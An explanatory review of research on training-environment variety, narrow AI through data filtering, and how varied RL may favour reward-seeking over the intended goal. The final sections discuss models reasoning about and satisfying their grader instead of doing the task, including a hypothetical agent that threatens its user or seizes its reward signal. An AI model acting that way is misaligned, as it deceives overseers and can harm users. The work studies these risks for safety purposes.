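
| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Calling several software functions at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Customer service for another retailer | 68.7% | 76.1% |
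| Long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The last of the three tests is the most interesting because it includes work, such as managing servers and grading assignments, that has little to do with selling computer parts. The share of these tasks that the model solved on all three runs rose from 9.3% to 17.6%. It also took more turns per task after training, 33.2 instead of 27.9, and Mehta and colleagues think it was checking its work more thoroughly. They attribute the transfer to the quality, diversity and realism of the environment. But they didn't train the model in any other environment, so they can't say whether a less realistic one would have worked as well, and they leave that comparison to future work. They work for Surge AI, the company that made the environment.

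*Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) compared the same task in two environments, using a small network trained from scratch. The agent learned to lift ten objects and to put three of them on a bed. The test was to put the other seven on the bed. The agent succeeded 40% of the time in a flat grid seen from above and 63% of the time in a three-dimensional room with simulated physics.

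The researchers then returned to the flat grid and changed only the view, showing the agent a smaller area centered on itself. Success rose to 60%, so most of the benefit of the realistic room came from one property that a crude grid can also have. Hill and colleagues think the new view helped because the agent always appeared in the same place, which made the rest of the picture easier to interpret. Hiding part of the grid without keeping the agent in a fixed place did not bring the same improvement.

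Movement also helped. An agent that could walk up to two objects and look at them from several angles identified unfamiliar combinations of colour and shape every time, while a network with nearly the same design that saw a single still picture was right 80% of the time. The number of words used in training mattered too. Hill and colleagues taught the agent to follow instructions such as "find something that is not a box" in a room with two objects. After training with 6 such words, it was right about new words only 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing, because it often went to the object it should have avoided. It was right 60% of the time after training with 40 words, and 78% with 100.

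These results help reconcile the two studies of language models, which use realism in different senses. ALFWorld is realistic in its subject, a home, but describes it in short, regular sentences. Mehta and colleagues' company is realistic in what the agent has to do there. Its records have conflicting dates and missing entries, and a search returns at most ten results with no sign that there are more. This environment would probably score high on both of Liu and colleagues' measures, though nobody has calculated this. The two studies are therefore compatible if the benefit comes from having to find the relevant facts and plan over many steps, and a realistic setting is one of several ways to require that.

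Mehta and colleagues' tests outside the training environment also all involved software tools, as the training did, whereas Liu and colleagues moved agents between shopping, household and puzzle environments. Mehta and colleagues' model also had about 45 times as many weights. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 300 environments, argues that transfer depends on whether two environments require the same mental skills, whatever their subject. The improvement on WebShop after training on SearchQA fits this idea, but the survey compares descriptions of environments and includes no training experiments to test it.

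### More attempts, more tasks or new environments

Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of additional training data a developer could buy: new tasks, more attempts at the same tasks, and environments with new rules. They favour new rules over new tasks, but accept that new tasks may be enough for an agent that will always work in one setting.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the difference. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion weights in mathematics and coding, software repair, web browsing and the use of apps. If $p$ is the success rate on the test tasks, they define the loss as $L=-\log p$ and fit the curve

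$$L=K D^{-\alpha}+L_\infty.$$

Here $D$ is the amount of one kind of data, $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited amount of it, and $K$ sets the scale. Doubling $D$ multiplies the rest of the loss by $2^{-\alpha}$, so that part shrinks faster when the exponent $\alpha$ is larger.

| What doubles | Exponent | Removable loss that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds, such as code repositories, apps or websites | 0.44 | 26% |
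| Structures within a world, such as different tools or scoring | 0.28 | 18% |
| Tasks | 0.24–0.27 | 15–17% |
| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | 7% |
| Starting states, with everything else the same | 0.07 | 5% |

In all 21 combinations of model, training method and subject tested, the number of environments (counting worlds and structures together) had a larger exponent than the number of tasks, and the number of attempts had the smallest. With few environments, adding tasks brought almost no improvement.

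In another comparison, the researchers kept the number of environments at 64 and varied only how many repositories they came from. They trained some software repair agents on 64 variants of a single repository and others on eight variants of each of eight repositories. On repositories not seen in training, the first group succeeded 18.0% of the time and the second 26.1%.

This supports only part of Zhang and colleagues' argument. They would count a change of tools or scoring as new rules, but within one world such changes helped about as much as new tasks did. New worlds helped more, perhaps because each brings its own contents and failure modes along with any new rules. Mathematics and coding had only one world, a server that ran Python programs, where changes of structure had an exponent of 0.41. In Banyan, the grid world in which an agent combines objects, the benefit also depended on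 what varied.

He and colleagues claim only that the order of the exponents is reliable, since the values change with the model and the subject. They also tested most agents in the same subject the agents had trained on. For example, the repair agents worked on new repositories but were still repairing software. The results therefore concern transfer between environments of the same kind and can't show whether training on more repositories makes an agent better at shopping.

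Generated environments could supply variety cheaply, so the researchers tested how far they can replace existing ones. With equal amounts of both, a generated environment was worth about 0.71 of a real one, a generated task 0.54 of a real task, and a generated attempt 0.34 of a real attempt. When the researchers raised the generated share while keeping the total constant, success fell 5% below the level with real data alone once generated environments outnumbered real ones by about nine to one. The ratio was about three to one for tasks and little more than one to one for attempts. The researchers suggest that environments are the easiest of the three to substitute because a computer has to run their code at every step, which exposes many errors. In these tests, generated environments could greatly extend a supply of real ones but could not replace them.

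Other studies from 2026 suggest the same on a smaller scale. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights got better at using unfamiliar tools as the number of training environments rose from 50 to 75 and then 85. The second improvement was smaller, as expected, since it came from adding 10 environments rather than 25. In *EnvScaler* (2026), imitation training in tool environments raised average scores on three tool-use tests by between 4 and 12 points, and RL then raised them further. Larger models gained more from RL, so the same environments may teach a weak model less than a strong one.

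In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), 20,000 artificial programming problems of four kinds prepared Llama-3.1-8B better for mathematics than 25,000 real problems from programming contests did. Variety is a plausible reason, although the two sets also differ in other ways.

Some experiments found transfer from very narrow sources. In *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), models learned to answer questions by searching a fictional world. They did about as well in new fictional worlds, including one ten times as large, and the better models made more searches when a question needed more steps. None of the facts in the new worlds had appeared in any training data, so the models must have learned how to search. But the new worlds had the same form as the old one, so the experiment tested transfer to new facts more than to new rules.

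*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) went further and tested transfer between types of environment. It trains a world model, which learns to predict how an environment will respond, such as what a computer terminal will print after a command. RL on terminals alone raised the model's prediction scores for terminals from 32.8 to 47.0. Scores also rose for environments left out of this training, by almost 12 points for software repair and web search and by 5 for other software tools. These gains appeared within the first ten training steps. So little training could hardly have taught the model how search engines behave, so the model probably drew on what it had already learned from earlier, broader data. Predicting an environment is also a different task from acting in one, and is closer to language-model pretraining.

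A developer who wants to keep an agent narrow would do better to limit the number of worlds than the number of tasks or attempts. But even training in only one world would not guarantee a narrow agent if the model had been pretrained on broad data. In most of these experiments, RL in a single environment strengthened one skill and weakened or slightly improved the others, but the model could still do many things that the environment had never required.

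## Whether capable systems can be built from deliberately limited data

A developer who wants a narrow system has to limit its pretraining data as well as its later training. The developer could train it only on data for its intended task, or on nearly everything except a few chosen subjects. Researchers have tried both, mostly with small models, and the resulting systems vary widely in how general they are.

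### Skills that depend on simpler skills

The best AI system in almost any field today is a general one. A model that excels at coding can usually also answer questions about Roman history and recipes. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) asked whether this generality is merely convenient or whether some narrow skills are hard to learn without broader training.

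They designed an artificial task that let them control how skills depend on one another. A network reads a string of zeros and ones. A simple skill is to check a few fixed positions in the string and answer 1 if they contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. A composite skill does the same for the combined positions of several simple skills. Extra digits at the front tell the network which skill to use, but it has to learn which positions matter.

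A small version might have strings of eight digits. Skill A depends on the first and fifth digits, skill B on the second and seventh, and the composite skill on all four.

| String | Skill A | Skill B | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10110010 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 11000010 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10011010 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 01100110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network that already has skills A and B can get the composite answer by checking whether the two simple answers differ. A network that trains only on the composite skill has to find all four positions. Finding three doesn't help, because in random strings the fourth digit is equally likely to flip the answer or leave it unchanged. The loss therefore hardly falls until the network has the whole solution. Ngo worried about this kind of loss landscape, where a good solution exists but training has no easy path to it.

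In the actual experiment, the strings had 64 digits besides the control digits. Each of four simple skills depended on four positions, and the composite skill on all 16. The number of possible sets of positions is

$$\binom{64}{4}=635{,}376\quad\text{for a simple skill and}\quad\binom{64}{16}\approx 4.9\times10^{14}\quad\text{for the composite.}$$

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an even mix of the five skills. Twenty-seven of the networks learned the composite skill within two billion examples, typically in fewer than 200 million. Another 40 networks trained on the composite skill alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

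The researchers suggest that a network computes the simple answers in its first layer and combines them in its second. This can't be the whole explanation, because 19 of 40 networks with only one hidden layer also learned the composite skill from the mix, though much more slowly.

The broader training in this experiment added only the four simple skills that make up the composite. The result therefore suggests that a network may need to practise a skill's prerequisites, but not that it needs unrelated subjects such as Roman history. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a large body of text.

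### How strongly real skills depend on one another

Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, had already looked for such dependencies in language models. Let $N_j$ be the amount of data a model needs to learn skill $j$ when it trains on $j$ alone, and $N_{ij}$ the amount it needs when it trains on an even mix of $i$ and $j$. They count $i$ as a prerequisite of $j$ if

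$$N_{ij}\le N_j.$$

The model then needs no more data in total, even though only part of it is about $j$.

One test gave a model chains of statements such as "r is 1, y is the opposite of r, b is the opposite of y" and required it to give the value of one letter. Here y is 0, so b is 1. A small language model learned to find the third letter in a chain with 35.9% fewer training steps when it also practised finding the first and second. In another test, the target skill was writing questions in Spanish. Models that also practised writing questions in English and answering questions in both languages had a 4.1% lower loss than models trained only on writing Spanish questions, although they were trained on a quarter as many examples of the target skill.

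These effects are much weaker than in the artificial task, since the models also learned both skills without the extra practice. However, at least in the test with letters, the model had already been broadly pretrained, which may have supplied most of the prerequisites.

Chen and colleagues found only 3.9% of the possible dependencies between sources in a collection of legal texts, but 42.7% of those between task categories in a large set of written instructions. A model that only has to handle one kind of legal text may therefore lose little by training on that kind alone.

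A developer could in principle build a narrow system by training it on only a skill and its prerequisites. But the prerequisites can be hard to identify. Chen and colleagues found that practising the tens digit of a sum helped a model learn the ones digit in 32% fewer steps, although nobody needs the tens digit to work out the ones. They also tried to sort letter puzzles automatically by the skill each one required. Grouping puzzles with similar text sorted at most 39% of them correctly, while grouping them by how the model's loss on each one changed during training sorted 61% correctly.

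### Specialists trained on narrow data

In some domains, narrow data is enough. AlphaZero needed no text to master Go. More recently, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained networks with between 8 million and 3 billion weights only on protein sequences. The training task was to predict amino acids hidden from each sequence. Without training on any laboratory measurements, the networks also learned to rank mutations by their effect on a protein, and the larger ones did this considerably better.

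These systems probably succeed partly because their narrow data already contains what they need to learn their tasks. A Go program that plays against itself starts with a weak opponent and meets a stronger one as it improves. A large collection of proteins contains simple, common patterns as well as rare and complex ones. But a system that handles complaints or advises on contracts has to understand what people want and how businesses work. A data set that covered both might look much like ordinary web text, so whether narrow data is enough to build a useful system probably depends a great deal on the domain.

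### Cutting a narrow system out of a broad one

Michaud and colleagues also tried starting with a broad network and reducing it to a smaller, more specialised one. Their main method was pruning, which deletes parts of a network. For each group of weights $g$, such as those connected to one neuron, they estimated how much the loss on the desired task changes without it,

$$s_g=\bigl|L(\theta)-L(\theta_{-g})\bigr|,$$

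where $\theta_{-g}$ is the network with that group deleted. They removed the groups with the lowest scores and then trained the rest a little longer. They compared pruning with training a small network from scratch and with distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce a larger one's outputs.

In one comparison, small networks had to classify handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy. Pruning generally required less data than distillation or training from scratch, which were also unreliable with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. The researchers then pruned a Llama language model with about a billion weights to specialise in predicting Python code. For a given size and loss, pruning again took much less data than the other two methods.

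This comparison leaves out the data used to train the original broad model. Pruning therefore needs less data only if the developer already has a general system, and a limit on training environments is meant to stop developers from building one. The developer would still have to secure or delete the original.

The researchers did not test whether the digit and Python models had lost other abilities, so it is also unclear how narrow the pruned models are. After some further training, deleting parts of the Llama model at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed to matter least for Python, which suggests that its knowledge of Python is spread across the network. The researchers did check for other abilities in the artificial task, where a network pruned to keep one composite skill often kept part of another. When they first trained the network on the desired skill with a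 penalty that pushes whole groups of weights towards zero, pruning removed the unwanted skill completely.

### Removing a subject from the training text

A less drastic way to limit training data is to filter out selected material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They wanted to keep the models from learning biology that might help someone build a biological weapon, so they compiled a list of terms from papers on such topics and flagged documents that contained at least two of them.

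The strictest filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage that used more specialised material. A weaker version, in which a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage, removed only 4.96% of the documents there. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

On the standard multiple-choice test for this kind of knowledge, always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of common sense, reading and 53 subjects outside biology, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

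Filtering training data by document is crude. If a page about farming contains one sentence about a disease, the filter must either discard the whole page or let the sentence through, and a model can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, while preserving everything else, including biology.

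In their method, a classifier first decides which tokens are medical. Training then minimises

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_t m_t\,\log \pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model can still read the medical tokens but gets no credit for predicting them. A stricter version also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. With the stricter version, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and one of them generated the sentence "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token filtering made the largest model slightly worse at biology but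 had no visible effect on its performance in subjects further from medicine.

Maiwald and colleagues found a similar pattern in protein models. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting viral sequences but barely changed their performance on other proteins. In both studies, filtering had a larger effect on larger models. In the protein study, this was because unfiltered models improved faster with size on viral sequences than filtered models did.

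### How long the effect lasts

Anyone who has a model's weights can continue training it, so a filter is useful only if its effect survives some of that training. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the filtered topic. That is more than ten times what models withstood when developers tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. Further training on unrelated text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the topic.

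Rathi and Radford also found that filtering was harder to undo than unlearning, a family of methods that try to remove knowledge from a finished model. In their largest models, undoing the strict token filter took 13 times as much training data as undoing a leading unlearning method.

The effects of filtering are more durable when training also actively suppresses the unwanted capability. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text and periodically adjusted the weights to make the models worse at predicting medical text. A billion-weight model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone did. Stronger suppression somewhat reduced performance on the text the researchers wanted to keep, but the trade-off improved in larger models.

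A filter that outlasts other safeguards may still be weak. Maiwald and colleagues found that further training restored the lost protein skills at modest cost, even in their largest models. They estimate that reversing the filter in O'Brien and colleagues' models would also be cheap for someone with suitable data and expertise. A filtered model may have to learn the missing subject almost from scratch, but one subject is a small part of what a general model knows. The training can be affordable because the model already has language, reasoning and the neighbouring sciences.

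A model can also use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 1,000 questions about the withheld biology, sometimes with a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. Suppression methods applied after pretraining made models worse at using such passages, so the researchers recommend combining these methods with filtering. However, no combination withstood every attack they tried.

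This weakness can be useful to a company that runs a model on its own computers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could give trusted users access to a database of the withheld material and deny it to everyone else. The developer of an open-weight model cannot restrict access this way, because anyone can download and modify the model.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese AI company Moonshot reported the effect of filtering on a far larger model, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion weights. The company found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws kept rising as training continued. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks used in RL. Moonshot removed both but kept general coding tasks. The company did not want to release weights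 that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

In Moonshot's test, a model must exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
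| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0% of tasks. But the released model still kept 47.7 percentage points of the unfiltered version's 57.2-point lead over K3, or about five sixths. K3 had also done poorly on an outside test. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% in a joint British and American study in July, while top American models averaged 76.2%.

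The removal may have had a limited effect because it came late. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, according to the Kimi website, so the model had already learned from K3's original pretraining data, which probably included material on security. O'Brien, Rathi and their colleagues, by contrast, filtered text from the start of pretraining.

The coding tasks that Moonshot kept may also teach much of the same skill. Repairing software and exploiting a flaw both require an agent to read unfamiliar code, work out how it behaves in unusual conditions, write a program, and find out why the first attempt failed. Model size could matter too, since K3.1 Pro is hundreds of times larger than any model in the filtering experiments. Moonshot's comparison cannot show how much each of these factors contributed, but it does show that a model can remain very good at a task after its developers remove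 the most obviously related material from the later stages of training.

### When general skill replaces missing knowledge

Medicine and hacking probably differ in how much a model can work out for itself. A drug's name and usual dose are close to arbitrary, so a model that has never read them is unlikely to derive them. The same is true of Drexler's example, Chinese vocabulary. But a flaw in a program follows from the code, which the model can read during the task.

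Protein models fall somewhere in between. Maiwald and colleagues compared how much models improved at predicting the effects of mutations as they grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights. On viral proteins, models trained without them improved 36% as much as models trained on unfiltered data, though the margin of error is wide. Some rules apply to both viral and non-viral proteins, so a model can learn them from either group.

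In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image models trained without any unsafe images still produced unsafe ones in 16.6% of tests, compared with 26.4% for models whose training images were 10% unsafe. A model may be able to combine harmless elements into a kind of image that was absent from its training data. Later training also undid some of the benefit of filtering, even when all the added images were safe.

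Rathi and Radford acknowledge a related problem with their method. Their classifier identifies text *about* medicine, whereas an ideal filter would remove whatever text makes a model better *at* medicine. A statistics textbook that never mentions a disease might still help a model interpret a clinical trial, and some medical text may add nothing to a model's medical ability. They suggest that future filters could directly estimate each passage's influence on an ability.

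They also warn that the benefits of filtering might shrink again in models much larger than theirs. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter missed, or from a few examples in its prompt. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes evidence that language models can piece together general knowledge from scattered hints in their training data. Researchers don't yet know when models can learn dangerous abilities from innocuous data, or how this changes with model size.

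### Why removing facts does not prevent generality

All these filtering experiments withheld knowledge, and none was meant to prevent general capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues removed more than 8% of their documents without a visible loss of general ability. That makes filtering attractive as a safeguard against misuse, but it also means that the filtered models are about as general as the unfiltered one. When given passages in the prompt, the filtered models could read and apply material on a subject that their training had mostly left out, which supports this conclusion.

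Preventing generality by filtering would be much harder, because there is no single subject to remove. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Documents about viruses have a recognisable vocabulary, but examples of persuasion or planning can appear in a novel, a court record or a football report. The abilities to reason and to learn from context draw on even more of the corpus. Removing them would require cutting the corpus until predicting the remaining text no longer depended on them, which would probably make the model much less useful.

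How far this conflict can be avoided depends on what a general model's ability consists of. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. If a model is general because it has learned many separate, task-specific skills, a developer should be able to transfer only the ones a task needs into a smaller system. If its abilities come mostly from one general method, an equally strong narrow system may need the same method, and could then use it to learn subjects its developers had left out.

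The evidence so far doesn't decide between these. Filtering can separate medical facts from most other knowledge, as one would expect if a model's knowledge had many separate parts. But a model could store facts separately and still use a single method to reason about them. The random pruning result is also inconclusive, because separate skills can share the same neurons. A stronger test would be to build a system that writes software as well as the best general models, then check whether it learns an unrelated subject any better than a much weaker model does.

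## How variety in training affects a system's goals

Training scores a system on its behaviour, and the same behaviour can come from different motives. A model that writes a correct program may be trying to help its user or to satisfy the software that grades the program. Both motives earn the same reward as long as they produce the same programs, but they may lead to different behaviour in a situation that training did not include.

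The variety of a training environment affects which motives earn the most reward. Limiting variety to keep a system's abilities narrow would therefore also influence its goals, and the evidence on whether that makes the system safer is mixed. Varied training may favour reward-seeking, in which a system reasons about what the grader will score highly and acts on that instead of just doing the task. But training with too little variety can teach a goal that matches the intended one only under training conditions.

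### A toy model of reward-seeking

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that varied training should favour heuristics that help in many contexts. Working out what the grader wants could help in almost any context, including a web shop, a code repository and a chemistry exam.

A system doesn't have to seek reward to score well. In the extreme case, it could memorise the right actions for every training environment without ever representing the idea of reward. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, presents a simple mathematical model of when training would favour reward-seeking anyway.

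The model sorts every attempt at a task into one of two kinds, depending on whether the system reasons about reward. Its expected reward in environment $i$ is

$$R_i=p_i\,r_i+(1-p_i)\,l_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of attempts that are reward-seeking, $r_i$ is the average reward of those attempts, and $l_i$ is the average reward of the others. The post calls $l_i$ the local skill, because it consists of habits that work in one environment and may be useless in the next. If 1% of attempts are reward-seeking and earn 0.5 on average, while the rest earn 0.2, the expected reward is 0.203.

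All three quantities change during training. Each lies between 0 and 1, so the model represents each by an underlying number that can take any value: $p_i=\sigma(z_i)$, $r_i=\sigma(x_i)$ and $l_i=\sigma(y_i)$, with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. If training pushes these numbers in whatever direction raises the expected reward, and lessons carry over between environments, they change as follows:

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\sum_j C^{z}_{ij}\,p_j(1-p_j)(r_j-l_j),$$

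$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=a_x\sum_j C^{x}_{ij}\,p_j\,r_j(1-r_j),\qquad \frac{dy_i}{dt}=a_y\sum_j C^{y}_{ij}\,(1-p_j)\,l_j(1-l_j).$$

Each $C_{ij}$ measures how much a lesson from environment $j$ carries over to environment $i$, and $a_x$ and $a_y$ measure how quickly the system can learn the two skills. In the first equation, reward-seeking becomes more common only while reward-seeking attempts score higher than the others. It also spreads slowly when it is rare, because training has few reward-seeking attempts to reinforce. The other two equations describe practice, with each skill improving faster when more attempts use it.

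Whether reward-seeking or the local skill becomes dominant depends partly on how quickly the system improves at each. Suppose reward-seeking attempts are rare at first but score higher. If the local skill improves quickly, it scores as well before reward-seeking has spread, and from then on reasoning about reward brings no advantage. In a single environment, reward-seeking can become dominant if it scores higher at first and the local skill is slow to learn. Even without that initial advantage, it can become dominant if the system learns to seek reward well quickly enough.

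### The critical number of environments

Suppose there are $N$ identical environments, and a fraction $c$ of each lesson carries over to every other environment. Learning is then $1+(N-1)c$ times as fast as in one environment. If the habit of reasoning about reward carries over completely ($c=1$) and local skills don't carry over at all ($c=0$), reward-seeking develops $N$ times as fast, while local skills improve no faster than they would in one environment.

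While $p$ is small, $1-p$ is close to 1, and the first equation simplifies to

$$\frac{dp}{dt}\approx N\,p^2\,(r-l),\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\Bigl(\frac1p\Bigr)\approx -N\,(r-l).$$

Let $G$ be the lead $r-l$ added up over the time that the local skill needs to catch up. In that time $1/p$ falls by about $NG$. Reward-seeking takes over if this is enough to bring $1/p$ down from its starting value, $1/p_0$, to almost nothing, so the critical number of environments is roughly

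$$N^*\approx\frac{1}{p_0\,G}.$$

For example, if the reward-seeking skill stays fixed at 0.5, the local skill starts at 0.2, and $a_y=1$, adding up the lead gives $G=9/8$. If 1% of attempts are reward-seeking at first, $1/p$ starts at 100.

| Environments | Fall in 1/p | Reward-seeking attempts when local skill catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 56 | 2.3% |
| 90 | 101 | Reward-seeking has already taken over |

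The critical number of environments here is about 89. If only 0.1% of attempts are reward-seeking at first, the number rises to about 890. Both figures are somewhat too high, because reward-seeking attempts also improve with practice in the full model. But they show why *Physics of RL* finds a nearly straight line when it plots the critical number against the starting share on logarithmic scales. A habit that is ten times rarer at the start needs about ten times as many environments to prevail.

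Variety favours reward-seeking in this model only because the habit of seeking reward carries over better than local skills do. If only a tenth of each lesson about reward carried over, the critical number in the example would rise from 89 to about 880. If local skills carried over as well as the habit, adding environments would speed up the learning of both equally and give reward-seeking no advantage.

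The experiments on language-model agents give some support to the assumption that local skills transfer poorly. After training in one environment, Liu and colleagues' agents got worse in others, and Xi and colleagues' agents improved in others by only about three points. Neither group measured how well a habit of reasoning about reward transfers, which the model also depends on.

The post also simulates environments that differ from one another, with more transfer between similar ones. It varies their number from 1 to 10,000 and places them in three kinds of abstract space. The critical number of environments again rises as the starting share falls, provided that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills.

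### Weak points of the model

*Physics of RL* calls several of its own assumptions strong and unrealistic. Real attempts don't divide neatly into reward-seeking and non-reward-seeking, a single number can't fully describe a system's tendency to seek reward, and lessons from different environments need not simply add up. The model also treats a skill used with reward in mind as separate from the same skill used without it, so an agent that has learned to write good software without thinking about reward has to learn it again when it does think about reward.

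That last assumption probably makes reward-seeking look harder to acquire than it is, because a system with a new motive would keep most of its old skills. According to the post, reward-seeking would probably win more easily in a variant where reward-seeking attempts benefit from local skills but not the reverse.

A commenter pointed out that the model leaves out how hard it is to acquire a skill. If one general habit can replace a thousand local skills, it is easier to acquire than all of them together, so training might favour it even when it starts out very rare. But if reasoning about reward works only with the help of a local skill in each environment, the system has to acquire both, and might do better to improve the local skill.

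The same commenter noted that arithmetic also carries over well and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. Variety favours whatever is useful across many tasks, including most of the abilities developers want. It favours reward-seeking over these only if thinking about the grader raises the score beyond what competence at the task achieves. This would happen if the grader had predictable flaws, or if the instructions were vague and the system could guess how the grader would interpret them.

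Reward-seeking isn't harmful by definition either. Another commenter imagined an agent whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The agent might suggest good exercise routines, threaten to kill the user for not exercising, or take control of the reward signal. In reply, the post's author agreed that a reward-seeking agent could behave just as its designers intended. What it does in a new situation depends on what it thinks would count as reward there.

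### How training spreads a trait

The toy model is one of several recent attempts to predict which traits become more common during RL. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows a tool from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. Let $T$ be 1 for an action that shows the trait and 0 for any other, and let $w$ be the factor by which a training step multiplies the action's probability. Since probabilities must still add up to 1, the average of $w$ is 1, and the trait's frequency changes by

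$$\Delta \overline{T}=\operatorname{Cov}(w,T).$$

If 10% of a model's answers show a trait and training makes each of those answers 20% more likely, the trait's frequency rises to 12%. The trait doesn't need to have caused the reward. If polite answers happen to be more accurate, a reward for accuracy also makes the model more polite.

*Trait Hitchhiking* first experimented with a simple table of actions. A hidden quality determined each action's reward, and the trait was only correlated with that quality. Training still made positively correlated traits more common and negatively correlated ones rarer, with the same reward in every case. A trait that no action showed could not spread, however useful it would have been. The study then tested the equation on small language models.

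The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the training of a language model. The model's state before RL gave some indication of how it would behave afterwards, but the frequency of a behaviour could change dramatically during RL. Predictions improved when they combined a behaviour's initial frequency with its average advantage over other attempts at the same task. The developers used these predictions to design filters and reward changes that suppressed unwanted habits, such as needless formatting.

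In the equation behind these predictions, a behaviour's share grows by a percentage that depends on its advantage and not on how rare it is. In the toy model, growth is proportional to $p^2$, so a rare habit also grows by a smaller percentage. A habit that starts at 0.1% instead of 1% would therefore need ten times as many environments to win in the toy model, but only about one and a half times as many under the equation. Both versions imply that variety can help reward-seeking, but a low starting share provides less protection against it under the equation.

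Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo, a company that studies whether AI systems deceive or scheme, worked with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers have mostly argued about these pressures in words, and the framework is meant to let them compare and test their arguments.

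It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. This is plausible because spreading 100,000 attempts over 1,000 environments instead of 10 cuts the training for each local skill from 10,000 attempts to 100, while a strategy that works everywhere can still be trained on all 100,000. In the toy model, by contrast, each added environment also adds training.

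Seth and colleagues found a comparable pattern in the skills of their agents in Banyan. Under the most varied training, the agents kept improving at what their tasks had in common but learned little of what was specific to each new set of tasks. The experiment did not test whether the agents represented reward.

The Apollo team verified the framework in several RL pipelines and on several models. The framework could correctly break down the changes within each run and still mispredict the effect of adding environments, which depends on how well each trait transfers. To test the prediction about variety, researchers would need to compare runs that use the same amount of computation and differ only in the number or kind of environments.

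### Measuring reward-seeking in real models

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down, or reason about the grader and then ignore the conclusion. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, therefore changed what a model believed about its grader and observed whether the model's behaviour changed.

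The researchers began with choices that should not matter to the model. Programmers can often write the same Python code either as a loop or as a compact list comprehension. The researchers wrote many artificial news articles, textbooks and academic papers in which the grader rewards comprehensions while another authority wants loops. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.

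The contrast rules out simpler explanations. If a model read only that its grader likes comprehensions and then wrote more of them, it might have inferred that users like them too, or the mention of comprehensions might have made it more likely to write them. When another authority wants the opposite, the model has to choose between the two. The researchers measured this choice by the grader gap, which is how often the first copy wrote comprehensions minus how often the second copy did. If those rates were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour.

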